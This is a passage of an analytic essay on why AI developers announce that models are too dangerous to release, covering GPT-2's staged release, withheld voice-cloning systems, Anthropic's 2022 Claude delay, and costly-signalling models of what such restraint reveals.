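The reason for the secrecy also matters. In another survey experiment, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, people generally disliked secret talks but accepted them more readily when the talks involved sensitive information or secrecy made agreement more likely. They were less tolerant when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. A developer that cites danger therefore gives the kind of reason people tend to accept.

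Partial disclosure may work better than silence. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examines "quasi-secrecy," in which officials selectively reveal secrets, for example through unnamed sources. Drawing on two national survey experiments, it argues that such hints can raise support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding. Publicity for the Norden bombsight similarly made bold claims about performance without giving the evidence.

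### Do warnings attract or repel?

Secrecy is only part of a dangerous product's appeal, since the seller also warns people about it. Bushman describes two rival theories of how consumers react. A warning may make the product a "forbidden fruit", which people want more because someone tells them not to have it, or a "tainted fruit", which they want less because they believe the warning. One explanation for the forbidden fruit effect is reactance, an unpleasant feeling people get when something threatens their freedom and relieve by reasserting that freedom.

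The experiments have mostly used films, television, music and games. In one by Bushman and Angela Stack (1996), 360 college students read one-paragraph descriptions of 12 invented films, and the films were more attractive to them when the description included a warning about violence. In a 1992 experiment with 65 British students, an album became more attractive when a note described it as the only one "declared legally obscene in Great Britain". The note, like the G4's label, relied on the authority of the state.

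Other tests found no such effect, including two early ones cited in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012). Austin (1980) gave 65 teenagers long synopses of invented films and found that the age rating did not make them more appealing. Christenson (1992) showed 145 children real album covers and found that a "Parental Advisory" label made the albums less attractive. A later meta-analysis by Bushman and Joanne Cantor found an average effect of 0.25 for males and 0.003 for females. Warnings repelled children under about eight and attracted older ones.

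Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the positive results came from prominent warnings on products that participants knew almost nothing about. They showed 657 Dutch pupils the full covers of real but unfamiliar DVDs and games, with the usual small symbols in the usual places. The average rating was 6.01 out of 10 from pupils younger than the age on the symbol, 6.02 from those who were old enough, and 6.00 when there was no symbol.

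Symbols warning of violence, sex and bad language made no significant difference to pupils aged 13 to 15. Among those aged 9 to 11, they lowered the average rating from 6.45 to 6.12. The researchers also found no effect in a separate analysis of 270 pupils who scored high on rebelliousness and thrill-seeking. The sample was large enough to detect even the smallest effect that Bushman and Cantor had reported, although some pupils may not have noticed the symbols.

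The contrast suggests that a warning has most influence when people know little else about the product. Someone who hears that a company has built an AI model too dangerous to release has a short description and a prominent warning, much like Bushman and Stack's students. Once the model is on sale, buyers have more information, closer to what a full DVD cover provides. But children choosing entertainment are a poor guide to how companies buy software, and violence may be part of what makes a film exciting.

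### How long the impression lasts

The researchers assigned labels at random, so their experiments are good evidence that a label alone can change what people think of a thing. But Travers and colleagues used small samples, and the findings on warnings conflict. The experiments also did not follow people for months to see whether they changed their minds when better evidence arrived.

The evidence that secrecy delays the correction of a false reputation comes mainly from the Norden bombsight. Practice scores contradicted its reputation from the start, but outsiders could not see them. Anyone could compare the G4 with its rivals as soon as it went on sale. One case of each kind cannot show how long a false reputation usually lasts, and wartime patriotism may have protected the bombsight's reputation as much as secrecy did.

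Holders of a secret also have a reason to prolong the uncertainty. Swedish Defence University's *Secrets confer status online* (2026) describes research on people who gain standing by hinting at what they know. Discussing the findings, David Bergman points out that if someone reveals everything, "both the secret and the value of knowing it disappear". The more valuable others think the information is, the stronger the incentive to keep hinting without resolving the uncertainty.

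## GPT-2 and unreleased voice-cloning systems: two early refusals to publish

OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 and then published it. Outsiders could therefore check the company's claims about GPT-2 far sooner than those about the Norden bombsight. Critics brought up the case again when Anthropic withheld Mythos in 2026. In the years between, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft each held back a system that could copy a person's voice from a short recording, while start-ups sold similar products.

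### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word of a text, using 40 gigabytes of writing from eight million web pages. Given an opening line, the model could continue it for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam.

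OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but held back the full model, its training code and its data. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but wanted to limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

Developers measure a model's size by its parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, list four releases:

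| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---:|---:|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, without announcing any later release stages. It adopted staged release in May.

OpenAI also shared larger versions of GPT-2 with four research partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the output. OpenAI's standard agreement barred commercial use and required partners to provide an update every four weeks. Partners had to show OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting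 them, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size but decided not to publish it after talking with other researchers. He accepted in *Addendum* that releasing his model would have less impact than releasing the original, but thought it would undermine his "overall message". Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible. Nvidia trained a version more than five times as large as OpenAI's. By November other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its staged release because it wanted to give the field a complete test case.

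Cornell's surveys helped persuade OpenAI to release the full version of GPT-2. People rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 on a 10-point scale, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version that anyone could already download and 6.07 for the version before that. The Middlebury researchers found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

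Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. These people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers attributed the discussion to media coverage, so the warnings may have briefly made the model more attractive to the people OpenAI was worried about.

The lack of misuse is only weak evidence that the fear was groundless. OpenAI released only the smaller versions to the public until November, and the researchers admitted that governments and sophisticated criminals were hard to observe.

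### OpenAI's wording and the headlines

In announcing GPT-2, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications" but did not call the model too dangerous to release. It described its release decision as an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI also reported that GPT-2 repeated itself, sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and produced reasonable text only about half the time even on subjects common in its training data. It acknowledged in a footnote that staff had picked the published samples by hand.

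Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the Guardian told readers to "brace for the robot apocalypse". According to The Next Web, OpenAI later said it had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but had not been sure it was safe. Its representatives also said they were more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

OpenAI nevertheless helped produce the coverage. It briefed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so the stories appeared on the same day. The Next Web calls this normal practice, but argues that OpenAI invited confusion by mixing news about one model with a discussion of the ethics of releasing models in general. Matt Gardner, a critic of the launch, wrote that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up" and complained that journalists had early access to the results while no researcher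 he knew of had seen the large model.

### A publicity stunt or a rehearsal?

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the academic reaction was largely negative. Many researchers thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only reason for withholding it was to attract media attention.

Packt Hub collected some of the complaints from Twitter. Mark Riedl called the episode "a win-win-win for OpenAI". He argued that the work was good, that withholding it made it look more important while preventing replication, and that the company got to talk about saving the world. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hyping research that other groups were also pursuing. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the AI software Keras, was among those who called the episode a publicity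 stunt.

How much GPT-2 stood out from earlier models depends on the measure. OpenAI tested it on LAMBADA, a set of passages in which the model must predict a missing word from the wider context. It got 63.24% right, only four points above the previous record. But its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, was 8.6, compared with a previous record of 99. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, cited this improvement in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, but conceded that most of it came from more data and computing power, not from a new method.

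That concession supports the critics' case, since a rival with enough money could do the same. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher whose post Zeus News reproduces, expected that any of dozens of good laboratories might produce similar work within a month or two, and asked what OpenAI could achieve by withholding its own version. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that models like GPT-2 are also the best tools for detecting the text they generate, so withholding them slows the development of defences.

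OpenAI replied that it was practicing for more dangerous systems. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that a field trying to build artificial general intelligence would need many past examples of how to handle risky research, and that if none existed, someone had to create them. Zelikman made a similar argument, calling GPT-2 a "good toy example" on which to settle expectations before the stakes rose.

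Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release had achieved little because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. It did have some influence. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release, and describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service in 2022, until someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

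It is hard to tell whether a company announced its refusal to gain publicity or to set a precedent, because it would have to announce the refusal in either case. Other companies can't follow an example they haven't heard of. The best evidence would be internal records from before the launch, showing whether staff mostly discussed the risks or the press coverage. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI employee, told Zelikman that there had been "a lot of discussion internally and externally" about releasing the model, but an employee's account during a controversy is much weaker evidence than such records.

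Almost a year before the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, so it did not invent the principle for GPT-2. It also called the decision a case study in its original post, before anyone had criticised it. But a company that expected to close its research for commercial reasons might have written the same charter.

OpenAI's later conduct gives modest support to the rehearsal explanation. A company that wanted only headlines could have stopped after the first day, but OpenAI went on to negotiate four partnerships, publish a model agreement for others to use, report on time, and admit that it had found little misuse. The embargo and the neglect of outside researchers, however, suggest that it wanted publicity. Lipton thought that both sides might be partly right. The follow-up work makes it unlikely that the refusal was purely a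 stunt, but OpenAI may well have wanted the attention too.

### What OpenAI could gain without sales

Withholding GPT-2 brought OpenAI attention, although it could not charge more for the model because it was not selling it. MIT Technology Review wrote that the decision "catapulted" the organisation into the public eye. The Next Web observed that the story immediately became about the decision, and that few outlets simply covered the research. This suggests that a full release would have attracted much less coverage.

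The attention may have helped with hiring. OpenAI ended the February announcement by saying it was hiring and inviting readers who were excited about building language models and "thinking through their policy implications". The November announcement ended with a similar invitation. The refusal might have attracted researchers who cared about safety and put off those who cared about open science, and OpenAI needed both. It is impossible to tell how many applicants the company gained or lost because of the episode.

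The effect of withholding GPT-2 on OpenAI's funding is equally uncertain. In July 2019, between the second and third releases, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. GPT-2 may have helped attract the money by showing that larger models worked better, but Microsoft could also have learned that if OpenAI had published the model in full. An investor of that size could also ask for a private demonstration, so it had less reason than the public to judge the model by OpenAI's caution.

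OpenAI gave up little by withholding the full GPT-2 model. It lost no sales, and it expected others to reproduce the model anyway. It lost some goodwill among academics and some of the free experimentation that outsiders would have done with the full model. Outsiders still built a code-completion tool and a popular website on the smaller versions. Because OpenAI gave up so little, its refusal is weak evidence that it was sincere.

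### Three systems that copy voices

In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a speaker from a two-second sample. Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) called it a breakthrough that might one day let blind people hear written messages in their friends' voices. Le, Vyas and colleagues reported that its speech was more intelligible than that of Microsoft's earlier VALL-E, with a word error rate of 1.9% compared with VALL-E's 5.9%.

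Meta released neither the model nor its code. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes Meta's researchers as saying they had to balance openness with responsibility. This was a departure for Meta, which, as Gizmodo noted, had recently made many of its other AI systems open source. TechRadar's headline, *Meta says its new speech-generating AI tool is too dangerous to release*, was stronger than the researchers' own explanation.

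Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) announced in *VALL-E 2* that Microsoft's new system had reached "human parity" in copying unfamiliar voices, meaning that it scored better than the original recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker on two standard collections of speech. They described it as "purely a research project" that Microsoft had no plans to turn into a product or open to the public. They also warned that people could misuse it to impersonate someone or fool voice identification, but did not give this as Microsoft's reason for withholding it. Live Science made that connection in *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'*, adding in the headline that scientists considered the system too dangerous to release.

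OpenAI's Voice Engine was a more commercial case. In March 2024, the company announced that the system could copy a voice from a 15-second sample and that it would "preview but not widely release" the technology. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) cited the risks of imitated voices in an election year. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had planned to admit up to 100 developers but cut the number to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists.

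Those developers had to get each speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI's announcement named several of the developers and described what they had built, including a video translation service and a way for a young patient to regain her voice. The announcement also served as a product demonstration. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024) reports that the company had applied to register the name as a trademark ten days earlier. The application suggests that OpenAI hoped to sell the technology eventually, though it may also have thought it too risky to sell that year.

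Customers were already paying for Voice Engine. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explained that the model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and a speech API since November 2023. The API offered six preset voices, each based on a 15-second recording of a professional actor. Willison (2024), a software developer who had built a tool on the API, wrote that this "really surprised" him. OpenAI was withholding only the ability to choose whose voice the model copied. This limited the risk of impersonation while letting the company sell the rest, much as Anthropic later sold Fable 5 with some abilities blocked.

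The companies' positions had diverged by 2026:

| System | Outside access when announced | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voicebox (Meta, 2023) | Paper and audio samples | Meta's research page still offers the paper and points to a demo |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, 2024) | About 10 developers; preset voices on sale | OpenAI sells voice copying to approved customers |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, 2024) | Paper and audio samples | Microsoft's page still says it has no plans to release it |

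OpenAI relaxed its restriction gradually. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices that December, though still only for "eligible customers". In October 2026 OpenAI required these customers to upload a sample of the voice and a recording of the same speaker reading a set consent statement, and allowed each organisation 20 copied voices. Its documentation does not mention Voice Engine, so a newer model may be producing the copies.

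### What the refusals could achieve while others were selling

People could copy a voice without waiting for any of these companies. When Meta announced Voicebox, Gizmodo compared it with products from the voice companies ElevenLabs and Speechify, which normally needed longer samples. By March 2024, Fortune reported, several start-ups were selling voice cloning, some to the general public. New Hampshire authorities were already investigating robocalls that had reached thousands of voters with an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. By 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was also letting customers copy a voice from a clip of up to two minutes.

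The refusals therefore did little to keep voice cloning from impersonators, although they may have delayed access to the most convincing or convenient versions. They did more to protect the companies. If a criminal used a start-up's product to rob someone, reporters would not blame Meta or Microsoft. A large, well-known company has more to lose from such a scandal than a start-up and less to gain from a small new market, so it might well refuse to release a system even if it cared only about profit.

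Withholding the voice-cloning systems also seems unlikely to have made customers want them more. A business that needed a cloned voice could buy one immediately and hear whether it was good enough, so the refusals probably impressed general readers more than buyers. By contrast, few people in 2019 had seen a computer write several coherent paragraphs, and most had nothing to compare GPT-2 with.

### Refusals that few people remember

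GPT-2 is a misleading guide to what a developer can expect from refusing to publish, because people remember it for the attention it attracted. Other developers made similar decisions in 2019, but none became a lasting symbol of AI's dangers. According to OpenAI's August update, Hugging Face, a language software company, decided not to release a large model based on GPT-2. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington initially withheld the larger versions of their text generator, Grover. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a small version of its model HAIM.

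If developers withheld 40 models and four of those decisions made international news, a refusal would bring such publicity one time in ten, but someone who had heard only of those four would think it reliably did. The real proportion is unknown because a developer can shelve a model without telling anyone. The voice systems only partly correct this bias, since reporters covered all three. Grover and HAIM are probably closer to the ordinary case.

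The same bias affects judgements about motive. Publicity-seekers are probably overrepresented among the refusals that people hear about, because a developer that wants only to prevent misuse can decline to publish without announcing it. This does not make any particular announcement suspect. The Voicebox and VALL-E 2 researchers had scientific results to report, and readers would naturally have asked whether they could use the systems.

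Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, had overseen a staged release of his own with Grover. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's attempt to design a careful process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

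## The delay of the first Claude and the theory of costly signals

OpenAI lost no sales when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic probably gave up a great deal three years later, when it held back a chatbot shortly before chatbots became enormously popular. Researchers in Washington applied the theory of costly signals and cited the delay as evidence that Anthropic was serious about safety. This angered OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because one of the researchers sat on OpenAI's board. The theory also explains how caution can stop being evidence of seriousness once it becomes profitable.

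### A chatbot held back in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training a chatbot named Claude. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, writes that Amodei knew a release could bring the company fame and fortune. But he worried about the consequences, and Anthropic kept testing Claude internally. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off a rush of investment. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV.

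Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, but the race began anyway. He told Perrigo of the delay, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but said it was "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amodei later called it "very commercially expensive".

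The delay helped Anthropic's reputation. Altman and Amodei were giving similar warnings about AI, but many people in the AI safety community found Amodei more credible. According to Perrigo, they saw the delay as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money and acclaim.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discussed the delay in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They wanted to help governments judge the intentions of other governments and of AI companies. They defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down or breaks its word, and listed four kinds:

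| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some later | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

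The definition fits tying hands best, since a sender bears sunk and installment costs even if it keeps its word. The list comes from research on how states make threats and promises believable. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) derived it by asking whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what happens next. In Quek's experiments, high costs of every kind made a signal more credible, but low costs did so only if they were reducible.

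CSET classified the delay of Claude as an installment cost because Anthropic was giving up future revenue. It praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke at other companies. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks in March 2023, but CSET judged that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed this signal of commitment to safety.

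According to the report, Anthropic hoped to promote better industry norms rather than recoup its losses by winning a larger market share. But people look for costly signals because they can't observe motives, so an assumption about Anthropic's motive cannot strengthen the evidence. Jack Clark, who had defended the GPT-2 decision at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". If Anthropic could earn back the lost revenue by keeping its reputation for safety, the delay was closer to a reducible cost.

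Anthropic could also have ended the delay at any time. Quek distinguishes between installment costs that a sender must keep paying and those it can stop paying, and notes that the second kind may need another commitment to support them. Each month of waiting was further evidence of Anthropic's patience, but did not oblige the company to wait another month.

### Toner and Altman

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she helped write the report. Futurism describes an email, seen by the New York Times, in which Altman complained that the report put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a leak of users' data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. The Times also reported that Altman discussed removing Toner from the board.

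Altman's remark is consistent with signalling theory. People discount a rival's criticism of OpenAI because the rival gains by making it, but a board member usually has good reason to protect the company. Some commentators thought that Toner should have raised her concerns privately or resigned first. Others replied that she wrote as a CSET researcher and that the report advised policymakers on how to interpret companies' behaviour and did not tell OpenAI what to do.

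The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Pressure from employees and investors led to his return five days later, and Toner lost her seat. She later said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

The quarrel over the report was one of several. Employees had complained about Altman's handling of safety and his push to sell products, and some accused him of lying. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner as saying that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch and learned about it on Twitter. She and her co-authors later compared that launch unfavourably with Anthropic's delay.

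### Spence's job applicants

The economic theory of signalling began with Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He asked what employers can learn from a job applicant's education when they cannot observe ability directly. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and education does not make either group more productive. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2.

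Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to raise their pay by 1, so they don't get the education. The more productive workers can get the same raise by spending 0.75, so they do. Employers then find that the educated workers are more productive, as they assumed. The same happens with any requirement between 1 and 2. Economists call this separating, because the two groups choose different amounts of education, which lets employers tell them apart.

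In a pooling outcome, everyone acts alike and employers learn nothing. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) uses a version of Spence's example to show that able workers may prefer this. If only 10% of workers are less productive and nobody gets an education, employers pay everyone the average of 1.9. In the separating outcome with the least education, an able worker earns 2 but spends 0.5 on education, leaving 1.5. Workers whom employers already trust therefore have little reason to get an education to prove their ability, and a developer with a good reputation may likewise have little reason to send a costly signal.

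Spence mentions in a footnote that education may have other benefits, such as enjoyment or status, which should count as part of the return. These benefits can ruin the signal. If everyone values the experience of getting 1.5 units of education at 0.6, a less productive worker who gets it ends up with 2 − 1.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is more than the 1 available without it, so everyone gets educated. Employers could separate the groups again by asking for more than 1.6 units. Publicity from restricting a release can ruin that signal in the same way, and outsiders may then need to see longer or more expensive restraint before they draw any conclusion.

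AI developers differ from the job applicants in Spence's model in two ways. First, they release models repeatedly and in public, so they can build a reputation for honest signalling, whereas Spence's applicants enter the market too rarely to do so. Second, Spence's employers soon find out how productive their workers are, but people outside an AI company seldom learn what harm a withheld system would have done. A mistaken belief about a developer can therefore last much longer than one about an employee.

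### When withholding is evidence of care

Spence's reasoning carries over to a developer that is deciding whether to withhold a dangerous system. Let *R* be the revenue it would lose and *B* what it would gain in publicity and benefits from partners. A careful developer also values the harm it would avoid, at *H*. An indifferent developer puts no value on that harm. The careful developer withholds if *B* + *H* is greater than *R*, and the indifferent one if *B* alone is greater than *R*. Withholding therefore separates them only when

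$$B < R < B + H$$

Suppose that *R* is 100 and *H* is 60, and that before the decision an observer sees a 0.3 probability that the developer is careful. The result depends on how much the developer gains from withholding:

| *B* | Careful developer's net gain | Indifferent developer's net gain | Who withholds | Belief that a developer that withholds is careful |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 20 | −20 | −80 | Neither | – |
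| 50 | 10 | −50 | Careful only | 1 |
| 110 | 70 | 10 | Both | 0.3 |

With these numbers, withholding the system is informative only if the reward is between 40 and 100. At a reward of 50, withholding proves that the developer is careful. At 110 it proves nothing, even though the careful developer is no less careful and would have withheld the system for half as much. At 20 even the careful developer releases the system, so some reward is necessary for anyone to withhold it.

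Real cases will often fall between proof and no evidence. If careful developers always withhold, *p* is the initial probability that a developer is careful, and *w* is the share of indifferent developers that withhold, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{careful}\mid\text{withheld})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)w}$$

Suppose that half of indifferent developers withhold, perhaps because their products would have earned less. The observer's belief that the developer is careful then rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46, so the observer should still think the developer is more likely to be indifferent than careful.

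So far *B* has been a fixed sum, but part of it may be a reward for seeming careful, which shrinks as more indifferent developers withhold too. Suppose withholding brings a developer 50 whatever people believe, plus 60 times the probability they assign to the developer being careful. If only careful developers withheld, *B* would be 110 and the indifferent ones would want to copy them. If all the indifferent developers did, that probability would fall to 0.3 and *B* to 68, so copying would no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium, about 9% of indifferent developers withhold and the probability is about 0.83.

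A reward for seeming careful therefore weakens the evidence only up to a point, but a reward for seeming powerful may have no such limit, since people who doubt the maker's motives can be just as impressed by its model.

### How the delay of Claude fits the model

Anthropic's *B* was probably small in 2022. As Perrigo tells it, releasing Claude would have made Anthropic famous, whereas OpenAI became famous for refusing to release GPT-2. Anthropic also had no privileged partners to benefit from, because it kept Claude for internal testing. The testing could have improved the product, but that alone would hardly make up for losing the chance to launch first. On this reading, the delay is better evidence of care than the GPT-2 decision is.

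*R* is the uncertain part. A decision reveals something about the person making it only through the costs that person expected, and the estimate of billions of dollars relies on hindsight. OpenAI intended ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous "research preview". If Anthropic also underestimated the demand for chatbots, it may have thought it was giving up much less. With an expected *R* of 30 and a *B* of 50, even an indifferent company would have waited.

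Anthropic later benefited from the reputation it had gained. By 2024 it had raised more than $7 billion, and its executives told Perrigo that their reputation for safety would help keep the company independent. These later gains weaken the evidence from 2022 only if the executives foresaw them. A small company could reasonably have hoped to benefit from trust eventually, but that hope would have been a risky reason to give up an early lead.

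### Care and capability in one signal

Calling a system too dangerous to release also advertises its power. An indifferent developer can profit from this advertising, which raises *B* closer to *R*, and outsiders may then mistake the advertising for restraint.

They could also be wrong about how powerful a model is. Suppose half of developers have strong models, with the *R* of 100 and *H* of 60 used above, and half have weak models that would earn only 20 if released and could do no harm. Outsiders cannot tell strong models from weak ones, so withholding brings any developer a *B* of 50. Every developer with a weak model withholds it, including the careful developers, who in this example care about harm but not about honesty. Among developers with strong models, only the careful ones withhold.

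Indifferent developers with strong models sell them. If 30% of developers in each group are careful, 65% of all developers withhold their models, and only 15% both withhold and have a strong model. An observer who hears that a developer has withheld its model should therefore lower the probability that the model is strong from 0.5 to about 0.23.

Outside tests can expose such a bluff. But once testers confirm that a model is strong, customers and investors will be more impressed, and *B* could rise from 50 to 110. Indifferent developers with strong models would then withhold them too. Independent testing can thus make a developer's claim about danger more believable while making its caution less informative.

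### What outsiders cannot see

*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on companies that exaggerate their environmental record, says that a signal's cost must be observable and hard for others to mimic. Outsiders can inspect a factory's expensive switch to cleaner equipment, but not the sales that an AI developer forgoes.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed economic model of how long a developer should let defenders use an AI system before releasing it to everyone. But it found no public data on what a delay costs, so it tried a range of values. The best length of delay depended on which value it used.

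Uncertainty about *B* weakens the evidence as much as having many imitators does. An observer who thinks *B* is equally likely to be 50 or 110 should expect an indifferent developer to withhold half the time, and the observer's probability that the developer is careful is again about 0.46. The developer knows more about these figures but has a reason to exaggerate *R* and play down *B*, because both make its caution look more expensive. Amodei may be right that the 2022 delay was costly, but he would have had a reason to say so even if it was not.

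Investors seem willing to reward caution but unable to recognise it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good. The paper recommends independent certification as a more reliable signal. If investors relied on a visible act such as withholding a model, careless developers would have an incentive to do it too.

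*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the related question of how perverse incentives change a signal's meaning over time. The first company to delay a product for safety may have little idea whether anyone will reward it, but later companies can see what happened to the first. The same delay could therefore be good evidence in 2022 and weak evidence a few years later, even if it cost just as much.

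### Developers that want trust for later

Indifferent developers may also gain more from a reputation for care than careful ones do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine this problem for states, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack, since it can exploit its advantage afterwards. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would, so adversaries can't use such costs to tell the two apart.

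A developer might likewise accept a loss now to avoid regulation, planning to drop its caution when a more valuable system is ready. In the numerical example, trust might be worth 50 to a careful developer and 110 to an indifferent one. Both would then withhold at an *R* of 100, so observers could not tell which was careful. The comparison is loose, because courts, customers and governments can still punish a company that breaks its word, while Patell and Guest consider a state that might become too powerful for anyone to punish.

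Intentions can also change, when new people take over or the same people come to want different things. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. The 2022 delay is evidence about the people running Anthropic that year, when it was a start-up with no chatbot on the market. By March 2024 it was selling a model that was, by some measures, the most capable available to the public.

In 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and promised only to match its competitors' efforts. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic may still have cared about preventing harm. When rivals sell similar systems, withholding one prevents less harm, so *H* falls and even a careful developer has less reason to withhold its own. An outsider would have trouble telling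 whether Anthropic changed its policy for this reason or because it cared less about harm.

### Evidence and protection

Caution can prevent harm even when it is profitable. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, three are careful, and each of the ten has a system that would do 60 units of harm if released. At a *B* of 50, only the three careful developers withhold their systems, which prevents 180 units of harm. At 110, all ten withhold theirs, which prevents 600. Observers can then no longer tell from withholding whether a developer is careful, but withholding prevents more than three times as much harm.

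Amodei seems to want something like this. He compared the 2022 decision to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry so that "everyone's incentivized to do the right thing". If he succeeded, outsiders could no longer identify careful developers by their restraint, but they would also have less need to.

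Commercial incentives usually discourage caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies may invest too little in preventing harm to others, especially when the harm is delayed or hard to trace. A reward for caution can offset this underinvestment, even if the reward attracts developers with no interest in safety.

In Spence's example of ordinary signalling, able workers spend money on an education that produces nothing except information for employers. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) calculates that such spending consumes half of the available surplus if the reward for being believed rises in proportion to the sender's quality and the cost of signalling falls in proportion to it. A developer that withholds a dangerous system also gives up something valuable, but withholding the system can protect people even if nobody learns anything from the decision.

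How much restricted access protects people depends on who gets the system and when. Landolt and colleagues simulate a race between attackers and defenders over newly discovered software flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and exploit it. Giving both sides a better model therefore helps defenders little. Giving it to defenders first does help them, but withholding it from everyone doesn't give them that advantage.

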